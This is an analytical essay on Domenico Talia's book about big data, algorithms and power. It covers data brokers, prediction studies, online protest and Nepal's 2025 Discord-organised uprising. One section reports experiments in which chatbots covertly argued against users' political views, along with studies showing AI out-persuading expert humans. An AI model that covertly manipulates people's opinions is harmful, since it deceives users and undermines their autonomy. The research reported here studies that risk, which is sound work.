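# Domenico Talia's "La società calcolabile e i big data" and its argument

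## The book, its author and the idea of a calculable society

*La società calcolabile e i big data. Algoritmi e persone nel mondo digitale* ("The calculable society and big data: algorithms and people in the digital world") is a book of short essays by Domenico Talia, who teaches computer engineering at the University of Calabria in southern Italy. Talia argues that data and algorithms make the behaviour of people and institutions traceable and calculable, and that this gives power to whoever holds the data. The Calabrian publisher Rubbettino released the Italian edition in 2018. World Scientific published the 184-page English edition, *Big Data And The Computable Society*, on 25 March 2019.

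The two publishers had different readers in mind. Mazzotti (2023), in *Il futuro, l'intelligenza delle macchine e l'Impero degli Algoritmi*, a review of a later book by Talia, calls the Italian volume a *saggio divulgativo* (popular essay) and identifies the World Scientific volume as its English version. World Scientific, however, recommends *Big Data and the Computable Society* to scholars in fields from computer science to anthropology. Talia's *Curriculum Vitae* of April 2020 lists the English edition among his scientific books and omits the Italian one. Mazzotti's label fits the text better, because the first chapter is an essay on a philosopher's idea that lists three references and presents no data of its own.

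The publishers' descriptions suggest that the Italian and English editions are the same book. The description of *La società calcolabile e i big data* covers technology and power, the risk of alienation, privacy and democracy, work, open data and public innovation. The English description covers the same topics in nearly the same order and adds social media. But similar descriptions are only weak evidence that the chapters match, and Talia may have added, cut or reordered some for the English edition.

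### An engineer who writes stories

Talia was about 58 when the book came out; the newspaper La Ragione (2021) gives his year of birth as 1960. He worked as a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, became a full professor at Calabria in 2001, and from 2009 to 2014 also directed ICAR, the council's institute for high-performance computing and networks. By his own count he has written more than 400 scientific publications. His technical books include *Service-oriented distributed knowledge discovery* (2012), with Paolo Trunfio, and *Data Analysis in the Cloud* (2015), with Trunfio and Fabrizio Marozzo. "Knowledge discovery" means searching large collections of data for patterns, so Talia is writing about methods he helps to develop. He also has a commercial interest in the field. Mazzotti describes him as a founder of start-ups and a technology consultant, and Talia's university page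 lists him as a partner at the firm DtoK Lab.

Talia is also a literary writer. Veltri, in *Le ombre di Talia e le memorie dell'infanzia*, credits him with story collections, popular essays, a travel book and a memoir of his childhood in a village between the Aspromonte mountains and the Ionian Sea. Nunnari (2023), in *L'infanzia al Sud*, names the village as Sant'Agata del Bianco, also the birthplace of the novelist Saverio Strati, and calls Talia a refined and luminous writer.

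The essays reflect Talia's background as a writer at least as much as his background as an engineer. All three references in the first chapter are to philosophy or political theory: Byung-Chul Han on digital crowds, Carl Schmitt on sovereignty, and Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri on empire. The book offers more social criticism than explanation of how the technology works, so its technical terms need some explanation.

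### What happens when somebody buys a tent

Talia opens his second chapter by defining an algorithm as an ordered sequence of operations that produces a result in a finite time. Recipes and long division both qualify. The time limit excludes any procedure that could run forever. Talia's reason for caring about algorithms is historical. Until a little over fifty years ago, he writes, only mathematicians and engineers dealt with them. Then computers began to execute them as software, and they became part of everyday life.

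Suppose that someone buys a tent from Amazon. The order itself is only a small part of what the company can work with. SmartData Collective, a trade blog, lists what a customer has bought before, what is in the basket or on the wish list, which items the customer has rated and reviewed, and what similar customers have bought. One person's tent is hardly big data. The records of all the customers together are: big data are very large collections of data, many of them left behind by people's everyday use of digital services, which software searches for patterns. A lecture in the same popular vein, Gresham College's *Big Data in Business*, puts the difference from ordinary data in terms of sampling. A pollster questions a thousand people and generalises to the rest. A company with big data can skip that step, because it has the whole population in its files. (The whole population of its own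 customers, that is. People who never shop there are missing, and they may well be different.)

The software then looks for correlations. According to SmartData Collective, Amazon uses item-to-item collaborative filtering, which starts from the products and finds those that the same people tend to buy. Suppose, as a simple example, that 10,000 customers have bought the tent and 3,000 of them have also bought a particular camping stove, while only 2 per cent of all customers have bought that stove. The rate among tent buyers is 30 per cent, fifteen times the general rate. It therefore makes sense to show the stove to the next person who buys the tent, and the program can do this without any information about camping.

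Guessing that a tent buyer wants a stove is a mild case of profiling, which means using data about a person to infer traits or predict behaviour. The inferred trait can be far more private. The Gresham College lecture retells a story about a shop that worked out that a young woman was pregnant before her father knew. The shop's manager apologised to the father. When the manager telephoned some days later to apologise again, the father, who had since talked to his daughter, apologised to him. The story gives an idea of what purchases can reveal, but it describes a single correct guess and doesn't include how many other customers the shop guessed wrong about, so we can't tell from it how reliable such guesses are.

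VareseNews (2021) describes an Amazon listing as a tool for getting people to buy. Stars and the number of ratings stand beside each product because other people's approval encourages a click. The company's search algorithm favours the products most likely to sell immediately. The word "free" appears repeatedly next to the shipping, and a notice that only two items remain exploits loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

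Amazon is in this example a data holder: one of the companies and public bodies that collect, keep and analyse data about people. Talia calls them "Big Data owners", but "holder" is safer because having data on a server does not settle who has a right to them, and one of Talia's own chapters is titled "Who is the Owner of Facebook Data?". The buyer of the tent knows that Amazon exists, but data brokers, firms that gather and sell personal data, are harder to see. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025), where PII stands for personally identifiable information, reviews a study which found that brokers take large amounts of data from people's interactions, preferences and posts on social networks, and conceal from users how and why they collect them. Talia gives brokers a chapter in this book and returned to them in *Privacy Merchants and Data Protection in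 the Age of Big Data* (2026).

### Recorded, predicted, steered

The phrase "calculable society" gets its meaning from the last theme in the Italian description, *la tracciabilità e la calcolabilità dei comportamenti*, the traceability and calculability of the behaviour of individuals and social bodies. A calculable society is one in which someone with the data can trace and calculate what people and organisations do. By this definition, a company, a political party or a ministry can be as calculable as an individual shopper.

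Talia (2019) translates *calcolabilità* as "computability" in the English abstract, which is slightly unfortunate. In the theory of computation, a function is computable if some algorithm works out its value for every input. Nobody has shown that a society is computable in this sense, and Talia's argument does not depend on it. The Italian word ordinarily refers to something that a person can calculate.

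Even in the ordinary sense, a reader can take the phrase in at least three ways, and they call for very different evidence.

Calling a society calculable can mean that digital services record people's behaviour. This is the weakest version of the claim and the easiest to establish. For example, a copy of a customer's file is enough to prove that a service recorded their wish list, ratings and order for a tent.

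A calculable society can mean one in which somebody can predict behaviour. Here the file is only the raw material, and the test is whether forecasts about new people are more accurate than a plain guess. Forecasts can pass that test and still be wrong about most individuals. In the invented example, recommending the stove to tent buyers works fifteen times better than picking customers at random, yet 70 out of every 100 tent buyers do not buy it. A shop can accept that error rate because a wasted recommendation costs it almost nothing, but the same forecast would be a poor basis for a decision about a particular person.

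It can also mean that somebody can steer people into acting differently from how they otherwise would. This is the hardest of the three to show. VareseNews can explain what a scarcity notice is for, but that doesn't establish how many people it influences. To measure that, a company using the notice would have to show it to a random half of its visitors and compare what the two halves bought.

It is tempting to treat these as steps on one ladder, with more data leading to better prediction and better prediction to control. They come apart more easily than that. A notice that two items remain can work on everybody alike, without any profile, and shopkeepers used the trick long before there were computers. Prediction can also do its work while leaving the customer alone. Talia's fourth chapter has the title "Anticipatory Shipping", Amazon's name for a process it has patented, in which the company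 sends an item towards a customer in anticipation of an order. What the forecast moves in that case is the parcel. (Nor does a patent establish that the forecasts are good enough to make the process pay.)

The Italian noun *tracciabilità* (traceability) covers recording, and *calcolabilità* (calculability) most naturally covers prediction. Neither covers steering people's behavior, which is much of what people fear from data holders. Any argument that calculability gives power has to show how it leads to steering, or identify a kind of power that doesn't require steering.

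### Twenty-nine short chapters

The English edition has 29 chapters in 184 pages, an average of about six pages each. Sorted by their titles, they fall roughly into these groups:

| Theme | Chapters of the English edition |
|---|---|
| Memory and forgetting | 5 Forgetting is More Difficult Than Remembering; 6 The Hypermnesia of the Network |
| Privacy and data brokers | 10 The Money with Which We Pay the Web; 11 The Privacy and the Toaster; 13 Data Brokers Know Us Without Being Our Friends; 22 Who is the Owner of Facebook Data? |
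| Work | 15 The Work of the Future and the Future of Work; 24 Amazon Bracelet, Amazon Go and Workers |
| Democracy and media | 1 Digital Swarms and Apparent Power; 17 Spied Democracy or Transparent Society?; 18 Digital Politics, Votes, and Polls; 19 The Internet Information Model and the Weakness of Old Media; 26 Surveillance and Digital Politics |
| Open data and public innovation | 14 Open Data and the Story of a Woman Who Knows Their Meaning; 16 A Strategy of Public Innovation |
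| Algorithms and data analysis | 2 Accountable Men and Algorithms; 4 Anticipatory Shipping; 8 Beware of that Data!; 12 When a Machine Learns Theology; 20 A Computable Society from Big Data Analysis; 21 Getting Value from Mining Big Data |
| Minds and the future | 3 Consciousness and Technological Alienation; 7 Dis-Education and Inverted Reality; 9 The Inventable Future and Netnography; 23 The Network Digs Inside Us; 25 Toward a New Cognitive Paradigm; 27 Imagine or Govern Our Future?; 28 The Tristanian Syndrome; 29 Toward a Possible Conclusion: Digital Twilights |

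Hypermnesia, in the title of chapter 6, means an abnormally strong memory. Some titles could go in two rows, such as the one about the Amazon bracelet, which concerns surveillance as much as work.

The groups are scattered through the book. The two chapters on work are numbers 15 and 24, and the title chapter is number 20. Talia keeps returning to his main idea from different angles, whereas a treatise would define it at the start and build on it. According to the publisher, each chapter raises and answers its own questions, which suits a reader who wants to read about data brokers and skip the theology. The format also lets Talia discuss a philosopher, a warehouse and a toaster in one book without having to derive any of these topics from the others.

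Six pages is a poor format for sustained proof, because it leaves room for a case and a moral but seldom for an objection and a reply. At the start of chapter 2, for example, Talia defines the algorithm, quotes the jurist Stefano Rodotà on the rights that protect people from automated judgements of their personality, and then lists what algorithms now do: they handle purchases and financial trades, fly planes on autopilot, find web pages for Google's users and choose what Facebook's users see. He then describes an experiment in which software judges from a reader's brain waves whether the reader has understood a text, and a few lines later he turns to the Moon landing.

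Talia defines algorithms so broadly that the definition covers every item on that list, but only some of the examples bear on a calculable society. Facebook's selection of posts depends on personal data, whereas an autopilot needs none. The brain-wave experiment needs electrodes on the reader's head, equipment that online shops don't have. Talia does not separate the relevant examples from the rest. That is acceptable in an essay, but readers who want to know whether the argument holds have to do it themselves.

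A public online preview of the English edition contains all of chapter 1 and the opening of chapter 2, and an account of Talia's reasoning has to rest mainly on these. The first few lines of each of the other 27 chapters are also online. They show his starting points, such as a supermarket loyalty card or the remote island of Tristan da Cunha, but most break off before he reaches a conclusion.

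## How data and algorithms give power over people

Talia makes the case that data holders have power over people at the start of chapter 2 of *Big Data and the Computable Society*. He mixes the steps with examples and warnings, but they come to four premises:

1. Algorithms now run most purchases and financial transactions, find web pages and choose what people see on Facebook.
2. Algorithms also search the resulting data and find facts about people, including some that the people concerned don't know.
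3. Data holders use these facts for their own ends or sell them.
4. This can harm people's rights, and it can let software settle what is right for them or even who they are.

Talia supports the claim about purchases, search and news feeds with familiar examples but no figures. Few readers would dispute it, but "run" covers two kinds of program. Some carry out a user's instructions, as when a bank's program makes a transfer for a customer. Others make choices that no user made, as when Facebook's program ranks posts, and only these have much to do with power.

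To show that data can reveal hidden facts, Talia works through one example, a brain-wave experiment, and adds that there are others. He only asserts that data holders use and sell what they find, in two sentences, without mentioning a buyer or a price. On the threat to rights, he quotes Rodotà but describes nobody who was harmed. He words this last claim cautiously, saying only that people can be harmed, and one good case would be enough to show that.

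### What data brokers know and sell

The claim about selling is the easiest to document. Reviglio (2022), in *The untamed and discreet role of data brokers in surveillance capitalism*, reviews research and journalism on the trade. Brokers get data from cookies, public records, other companies and free software kits that app developers build into their products. Their customers include advertisers, employers, banks, insurers and police departments. Oracle claimed to hold data on more than two billion people and to be able to infer over 30,000 attributes for each. Brokers can also infer that somebody drinks too much, is depressed or has just gone through a break-up, sometimes only from how the person types or swipes.

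These are facts only if the inferences are right. A broker can sell a wrong guess as easily as a correct one.

Hardly anyone can know what they have agreed to online, because reading the conditions of every website a person visits would take 201 hours a year, according to a calculation Reviglio cites. This weakens the usual defence of the trade, that people knowingly give up some privacy in exchange for free services. But Reviglio also reports that most studies have struggled to substantiate the harms critics fear, such as discriminatory profiling. There is therefore much better evidence that brokers sell profiles than of how the profiles affect people.

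### What the brain-wave study measured

Talia gives one worked example, a study by Julia Mossbridge, a psychologist at Northwestern University. By his account, her team recorded the brain waves of 28 volunteers as they read the opening of Émile Zola's novel *Doctor Pascal*, once in the right order and once with the words shuffled. From these recordings, an algorithm could tell with 90 per cent accuracy whether a reader had understood the text, and so could expose people who only claimed to understand it.

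The original paper, by Mossbridge, Grabowecky and colleagues (2013), *Neural activity tied to reading predicts individual differences in extended-text comprehension*, describes something narrower. The 28 students saw 1,182 words, one every half-second, and pressed a button whenever the word "and" appeared. After reading the words in the right order, they answered four quiz questions. The 15 students who got three or four right counted as good comprehenders and the other 13 as poor ones. For each student, the researchers subtracted the brain's response to "and" in the story from its response to "and" in the shuffled text. They trained a program to sort good comprehenders from poor ones by this difference. The program was right 88 per cent of the time on students left out of a given round of training.

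The shuffled reading served as a baseline, and the accuracy figure does not measure how well the program told ordered text from shuffled text. Mossbridge told Education Week (2013) that the team wanted to "subtract out decoding and word identification" and look only at comprehension. If the program had only told the two readings apart, it would have shown very little about understanding, since a person can read every sentence of Zola in the right order and still fail to follow the text.

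Matching a quiz score is a better result than that, and well above the 54 per cent that the program would have got by calling everybody a good comprehender. It is still a long way from a general detector of understanding. The method failed when the researchers used either reading alone, so a new reader would also have to read shuffled Zola for ten minutes. They tested only one text and one group of readers. The program also chose its ten most useful electrodes using data from all 28 students, including those it then classified, so 88 per cent may overstate its accuracy. The signal is probably real, because accuracy fell sharply when Mossbridge and colleagues repeated the procedure with the labels "good" and "poor" shuffled. Across all 28 students, the signal had a correlation of 0.54 with the quiz score, which rises to 0.80 if three outliers are left out. Nobody in the experiment pretended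 to have understood, so it didn't test the unmasking that Talia describes.

Later research has not closed the gap. *Detecting reading induced confusion using EEG and eye tracking* reports detecting confusion with an average accuracy of 77 per cent in 11 adults, who read short paragraphs while researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. A far larger project, *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*, used data from 723 people. At best, the program's top ten guesses from 250 candidates included the right word 37 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent by chance. But that program identifies words, and a reader can take in a word without understanding the text.

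Talia concludes that the program has become, in this one respect, "more intelligent" than the people who wrote it. The example supports the premise that software can find facts people can't see for themselves, but not the conclusion about intelligence. Nobody told the program where on the scalp to look, and out of 64 electrodes it settled almost entirely on one near the front of the head. A researcher could hardly have seen that in the raw recordings. But kitchen scales can detect a gram that a cook can't feel, and that doesn't make them more intelligent than the cook. The researchers chose the word "and", the subtraction and a mathematical step that sharpens the location of the signal, and the program failed if any one of these was missing. They also supplied the right answers, from a quiz that a person can mark in a minute.

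### Predicting a child's life from 12,942 variables

It is easier to find a current fact about someone than to forecast what will happen to them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of such forecasts, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017.

The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9, and had later visited homes and tested the children. This gave 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. Teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had been evicted or had suffered material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job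 training. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted the rest. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

Salganik and colleagues scored the entries with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the forecasts ÷ squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11 per cent smaller than guessing the average would. A simple model did almost as well as the winners using four variables, three describing the mother when the child was born and one measuring the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. The entries' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. They were worst for unusual cases, such as children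 with very high or very low grades and families who faced eviction. A school or welfare office would most want to find these cases.

That was in 2017, and machine learning has improved a great deal since. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, returned to the same families and tested up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including the teenager's height (0.62), the household's income (0.53) and whether the carer was married to the child's other parent (0.63), but these tend to change slowly or follow a known course. For height, a model using only the child's sex and height at age 9 did nearly as well as the best one. Across all 484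 outcomes, the chosen model's median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods, and they leave open whether newer ones would do better. It is also fair to ask whether a survey of a few thousand families tells us much about companies with data on billions of people. More data does help, but the kind of data matters too. As Cantrell and colleagues report, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, found that a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government register did. The main reason was that the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. This is awkward for the idea that behaviour is calculable from the traces it leaves, because asking worked better than tracing. (Some traces do record intentions, of course.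 A tent on an Amazon wish list is one.)

These studies also concern predictions six years ahead, whereas a shop wants to know what somebody will buy this week, and Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to be higher over shorter periods. The results are strong evidence against the idea that a data holder can work out the course of a person's life, but much weaker evidence against the usefulness of data for recommending products.

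### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Forecasts aside, Talia needs evidence that data holders can change what people think or do. Chatbots make this easier to test.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation openly aimed at changing their minds. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

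The covert figure is an average that depends on how often the policy came up and how well the arguments worked when it did. Most people probably don't talk to a chatbot about economic policy very often, whereas participants in the open conversation were certain to hear the arguments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into the same two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies because they guarantee that people receive the message, while a real chatbot can't force anybody into a political argument.

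Chatbots are very good at persuading people once they are listening. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a study of 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that models moved opinion by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. This would have been a much better example for Talia of software that outdoes people. The effects can also last. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour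 as well.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, objects that nobody has found persuasion on this scale outside the experiments. That is a reason for doubt, but not a strong one, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to notice.

Velez and colleagues did not set out to test how much profiles contribute to this. Their covert chatbot worked against the user's opinion on one policy, a personal fact that a pollster could get by asking. A company with years of somebody's purchases and messages might do better. Argyle and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the value of profiles. They found that messages an AI tailored to the individual changed people's minds, but were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. A profile may still help a campaign decide whom to approach.

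On this evidence, getting people's attention matters more than knowing a lot about them. That weakens the argument that data alone gives power. It weakens an argument about Facebook less, because Facebook has both people's data and their attention.

### Power without good predictions

A defender of Talia can accept all these results and still argue that data holders have power, because a company can gain a great deal without being good at predicting or persuading any particular person.

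Data and algorithms can give power over people through small average effects on large groups. If a covert chatbot shifts opinion by 1 percentage point among ten million users, 100,000 people change their minds, which could decide a close referendum. This estimate is generous because it assumes that people vote according to the opinions they give researchers. Opponents might also offset the effect with their own campaign, although they couldn't run it inside a chatbot that someone else controls.

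The better reply concerns decisions about credit and jobs, where the data holder or its customer doesn't need to change anybody's mind because it decides who gets the loan or the interview. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families to find out why forecasts of life outcomes go wrong. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, they point out that people often act on such forecasts even though they can be surprisingly inaccurate.

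An invented example shows why a bank might do so. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a loan, the bank has money for 50,000 of them, and 10 per cent of all applicants would fail to repay. A broker's score divides them into a safer half, in which 6 per cent would default, and a riskier half, in which 14 per cent would. This forecast is very poor by the standard of the Fragile Families Challenge, with an R² of about 0.02. The bank should still want it, because lending to the safer half would lead to 3,000 defaults, compared with about 5,000 if the bank picked borrowers at random. But 43,000 of the 50,000 people it turned away would have repaid.

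The score is not to blame for all 43,000 refusals, since a lottery would have turned away even more good borrowers, about 45,000. But someone who loses a lottery at one bank can try again at the next. If every bank buys the same score from the same broker, the same people are refused each time, and they may never find out why. Talia's fear that software will determine who people are is most plausible here, because the banks treat the score as all there is to know about an applicant.

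It is less clear how much of this power comes from big data. Banks turned people down based on paper files long before they had computers, and their power to do so comes from having the money. In the study of 484 outcomes, a single variable predicted outcomes almost as well as thousands did. Even with a mediocre score, though, a large data holder can extend this power by scoring nearly everybody, cheaply, for every bank and employer at once.

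## Why Talia thinks online protest does not balance that power

In the first chapter of *Big Data and the Computable Society*, Talia argues that online protest has much less power than it seems to, even though the internet lets millions of people complain together about what a bank, a company or a government decides about them. In that chapter he is mainly concerned with financial and political power and doesn't mention data holders, so his argument applies to Amazon or a data broker only by extension.

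Talia agrees with optimists about digital media that social networks let anybody answer anybody, whereas newspapers, radio and television send messages one way. But being able to answer each other doesn't make people equally powerful. A minister who gets ten thousand furious replies still holds office and can use the same network to reach the same people.

Online anger also rises and fades fast. People write posts almost as quickly as they talk, with as little thought, and drop the subject when the next outrage arrives. A march happens at a set time and place, which in Talia's view gives it a persistence that posts lack. He also argues that online protest increasingly replaces the older kind, because posting seems to be enough. The participants have weak ties to each other and mostly amplify their own voices, so they don't form a stable "We" with proposals of its own.

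For Talia, then, the crowd has only apparent power, because it seems to have influence but doesn't change decisions or rules. He compares this power to a placebo and writes that it "gratifies but does not solve". The comparison depends on his claim that online protest replaces offline protest, since a placebo does most harm when the patient takes it instead of real medicine. Talia offers no evidence for that claim. The chapter doesn't name any protest, online or offline, or show that the people who post would otherwise have marched.

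### Han's swarm and Schmitt's sovereign

Talia takes much of this from Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born German philosopher. Han's *In the Swarm* (2017) contrasts the crowds of the industrial age with the digital swarm, his name for people who react together online without forming a lasting group. A crowd, such as organised workers, has a common spirit and can therefore confront the people in power. Members of a swarm each keep a profile and compete for attention. They sit alone in front of screens and "do not march".

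Han also adapts the German jurist Carl Schmitt's claim that the sovereign is whoever decides when there is a state of exception, in which the normal rules stop applying. Han first restates this in terms of sound, so that the sovereign is whoever can silence everyone at once. He then adapts it to the internet, writing "Sovereign is he who commands the shitstorms of the Net". A shitstorm is a sudden wave of online abuse.

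Talia reads the line as ironic and replies that mass criticism gives people only an apparent sovereignty. This doesn't quite answer Han, because his sovereign commands the storm and the people caught up in it don't. *Schwarm und Idiot*, a German critique, objects instead that commanding a shitstorm requires a working hierarchy, yet Han himself says that shitstorms flourish where hierarchies are flat. Han's line makes more sense if the commander stands outside the crowd. A company that ranks and removes posts is the obvious candidate, though Talia doesn't draw that conclusion.

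He also differs from Han on how much online crowds damage established power. Talia keeps Han's view that shitstorms hit only individuals and leave power relations unchanged, but not Han's claim, a few pages earlier, that answering back is "destroying the existing regimes of power".

Their other disagreement is about the crowd's members. Han calls them isolated, and Talia objects that they are weakly connected. Unlike isolated people, who can't organise at all, weakly connected people can at least tell each other where and when to meet, and their ties can grow stronger. Talia can therefore allow for exceptions that Han's theory has trouble explaining.

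### Hardt and Negri's multitude

The political theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri are much more hopeful. In *Empire* (2000) they describe a global capitalist order with no centre and no fixed territory. Its opponent is the "multitude", a mass of different people who communicate over networks and act together. In the passages that Han quotes, the multitude is strong because it is "the real productive force of our social world", and Empire merely lives off its work. Everyone who works under capital therefore potentially belongs to "the class of those who refuse the rule of capital". If the system depends on their work, they can stop it by refusing to work.

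Han replies that it makes no sense to speak of a class when there is only one. He argues that nobody rules the empire because people now exploit themselves, working to exhaustion while they think they are free. Talia agrees with Han and adds that the online crowd cuts across social classes, so it can't become a counter-power. This addition does little to weaken Hardt and Negri's case, because they define the multitude broadly enough to include everyone who works. Talia's point about weak ties is stronger, because refusing works only if many people do it at once, and each of them has to trust that the others will. Even so, Hardt and Negri claim only that the multitude has potential, and Talia would need evidence from actual protests to show that people cannot realise it.

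### The many who forward and the few who write

Talia divides people online into a large mass who receive information and pass it on without checking it, and a much smaller group who produce information, opinions and analysis of their own. He calls the first group "digital neo-proletarians" and expects the second to play a progressive role.

Talia is probably right that few people write. Alvisi and Tesconi (2026) studied one Italian protest chat in *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* and found that 651 of its 9,533 members posted. But Talia treats originality as if it went together with accuracy. False stories have original authors too, and someone who forwards an accurate report does more good than someone who makes up a false one. Forwarding the time and place of a march is also useful.

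### What the concession gives away

Talia concedes in a single sentence that more continuous and stable online activity sometimes has lasting effects in the outside world. This is consistent with his conclusion that online protest fades "in most cases", but it weakens his explanation. There would be no exceptions if digital communication were too fast and thin for any lasting group to form. If there are exceptions, something besides the medium must explain why some protests succeed and others fail, perhaps money, leaders or an organisation.

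Talia doesn't specify what that is or how long the activity must last, so a defender could call every success "sustained" and every failure a swarm, and no case would count against Talia's argument. A fair test needs a crowd that was plainly fast and loosely connected.

### Nepal, September 2025

On 4 September 2025 the Nepalese government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, for failing to register under new rules. Many young people were already angry about corruption, and about videos of politicians' children showing off their wealth. Green European Journal's *Online Against an Offline State* follows what happened next through the messages on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. (The journal counts Discord among the blocked platforms, whereas Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord* has it escaping the initial ban.)

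People had planned a protest in Kathmandu for the morning of 8 September, but they had no central way to coordinate it. The evening before, 18-year-old Shaswot Lamichhane and the small non-profit Hami Nepal set up a Discord server. At 11.27 that night only 217 people were online. Within a few hours, users had built a website and written a manual that gave volunteers roles such as medic or legal contact. The organisers asked 140 influencers to share a link to the server. By ten the next morning, more than 2,000 people had gathered.

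The organisers soon lost control of the march. Some protesters broke through the barricades near parliament. At 12.33 a moderator told everybody to fall back, with little effect, and about eight minutes later users reported gunfire. Security forces killed 19 people that day, and the government agreed to restore social media. On 9 September crowds burned the parliament, the Supreme Court and the main government offices. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned, and the army took control. In all, 76 people died, 41 of them in fires, by the army's count.

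The army then asked the protesters' representatives who should lead the country, and they polled the server, which by then had 160,000 members. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won with 3,833 of 7,713 votes, just under half. Fewer than 5 per cent of the server's members voted, a number equal to about 0.04 per cent of Nepal's registered voters. The poll had no legal force. Karki became interim prime minister because, as Real Instituto Elcano's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* reports, the president and military leaders accepted the result.

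Here an online crowd did help to change decisions. The government backed down on the ban on the day of the march and fell the day after. Talia's concession doesn't cover this, because the server was less than 48 hours old when Oli resigned. Online protest also helped to bring people into the street rather than replacing physical protest. This counts against the placebo comparison and Han's belief that people online do not assemble.

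A defender of Talia can reply that physical events (the march, the shootings and the fires) brought down the government. This is a strong reply. Rana (2026), in *A generational change in Nepali politics*, describes a country that exploded in anger after the killings, and a chat server could hardly have caused that alone. But Lamichhane told the Green European Journal that the protesters would have needed far longer to achieve the same result without social media. Talia's thesis would hold if it were limited to protest that stays entirely online, but he claims more than that.

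Later events support Talia's argument better. The server grew too fast for its moderators, and calls for strategy competed with calls to burn police officers' homes. The Nation (2025) reported that one faction demanded Karki's replacement almost immediately after her appointment. Elcano, a Spanish think tank, argued that digital protests tend to dissolve, and that Nepal's new leaders would need a party with enough candidates and a rural organisation.

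The Rastriya Swatantra Party, which had won 20 seats at the previous election, took 182 of 275 in March 2026. Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu whose name had appeared thousands of times on the server, became prime minister on 27 March. The protest therefore had a lasting effect, but through a party that already existed. In Bangladesh, young protesters founded their own party, which won six of 300 seats.

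It is less clear that the way Nepal is governed has changed. According to The Kathmandu Post's *Balendra Shah administration goes fast with ordinances* (2026), Shah's government issued 13 ordinances, which are laws made without a vote in parliament, in under eight months, although it has a majority of nearly two-thirds. Shah still prefers Facebook to other platforms, including for political messages, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Move fast and break things* (2026). Talia would expect this, since he thinks people in power use the new channels to spread their own message.

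The case also gives no reason to think that online protest can restrain data holders. The protesters wanted Facebook and Instagram back. They helped to topple a prime minister in two days, but they had no power over TikTok, which had registered and so escaped the ban. On the day of the shootings, TikTok cut live feeds and removed protest videos, and users had no way to appeal.

### How long such protests last

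Nepal is evidence that online protest sometimes works, but not that it usually does. Lamichhane himself thinks that nearly all protests fail. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) argues that civil resistance became less effective during the 2010s, partly because the movements' structure had changed. Tufekci, in *Twitter and Tear Gas*, describes a tension between digital organising and long-term political impact. Part of the reason is that the links between participants are weak, as Talia argues.

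Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age* and test it on the Yellow Vests, a French movement that began with an online petition against fuel prices. About 288,000 people, by the official count, joined its first day of protest on 17 November 2018. The researchers used the uneven spread of 4G coverage to isolate the effect of early online activity, and found that it led to more roadblocks. The roadblocks then set off a second wave of activity on Facebook. After that, the street protests shrank while the Facebook pages stayed busy for months, whereas Talia would have expected the online activity to fade first.

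Their explanation is that moderates and radicals need each other but get on badly. In simplified form, a moderate's payoff from joining a protest is:

payoff = willingness − cost + α × (share protesting peacefully) − β × (share protesting violently)

α measures how strongly peaceful protesters attract the moderate, and β measures how strongly violent ones repel them. Suppose willingness falls short of cost by 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 1, and 40 per cent of people protest peacefully. If another 5 per cent are violent, the payoff is −0.1 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05, and the moderate joins. If 15 per cent are violent, the payoff drops to −0.05 and the moderate stays at home. That lowers the peaceful share, which makes the next moderate more likely to leave. Social media helps the movement at first by showing how many people are unhappy, but later drives moderates away by showing how many are radical.

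The Facebook data fit this account. Between late October 2018 and early April 2019, the share of antagonistic messages rose from 15 to 30 per cent. About half of the radicalisation came from moderates leaving pages where discussion had become more radical. Boyer and colleagues could follow individual commenters but not individual marchers, so they can't show directly that the same people also stopped protesting in the street.

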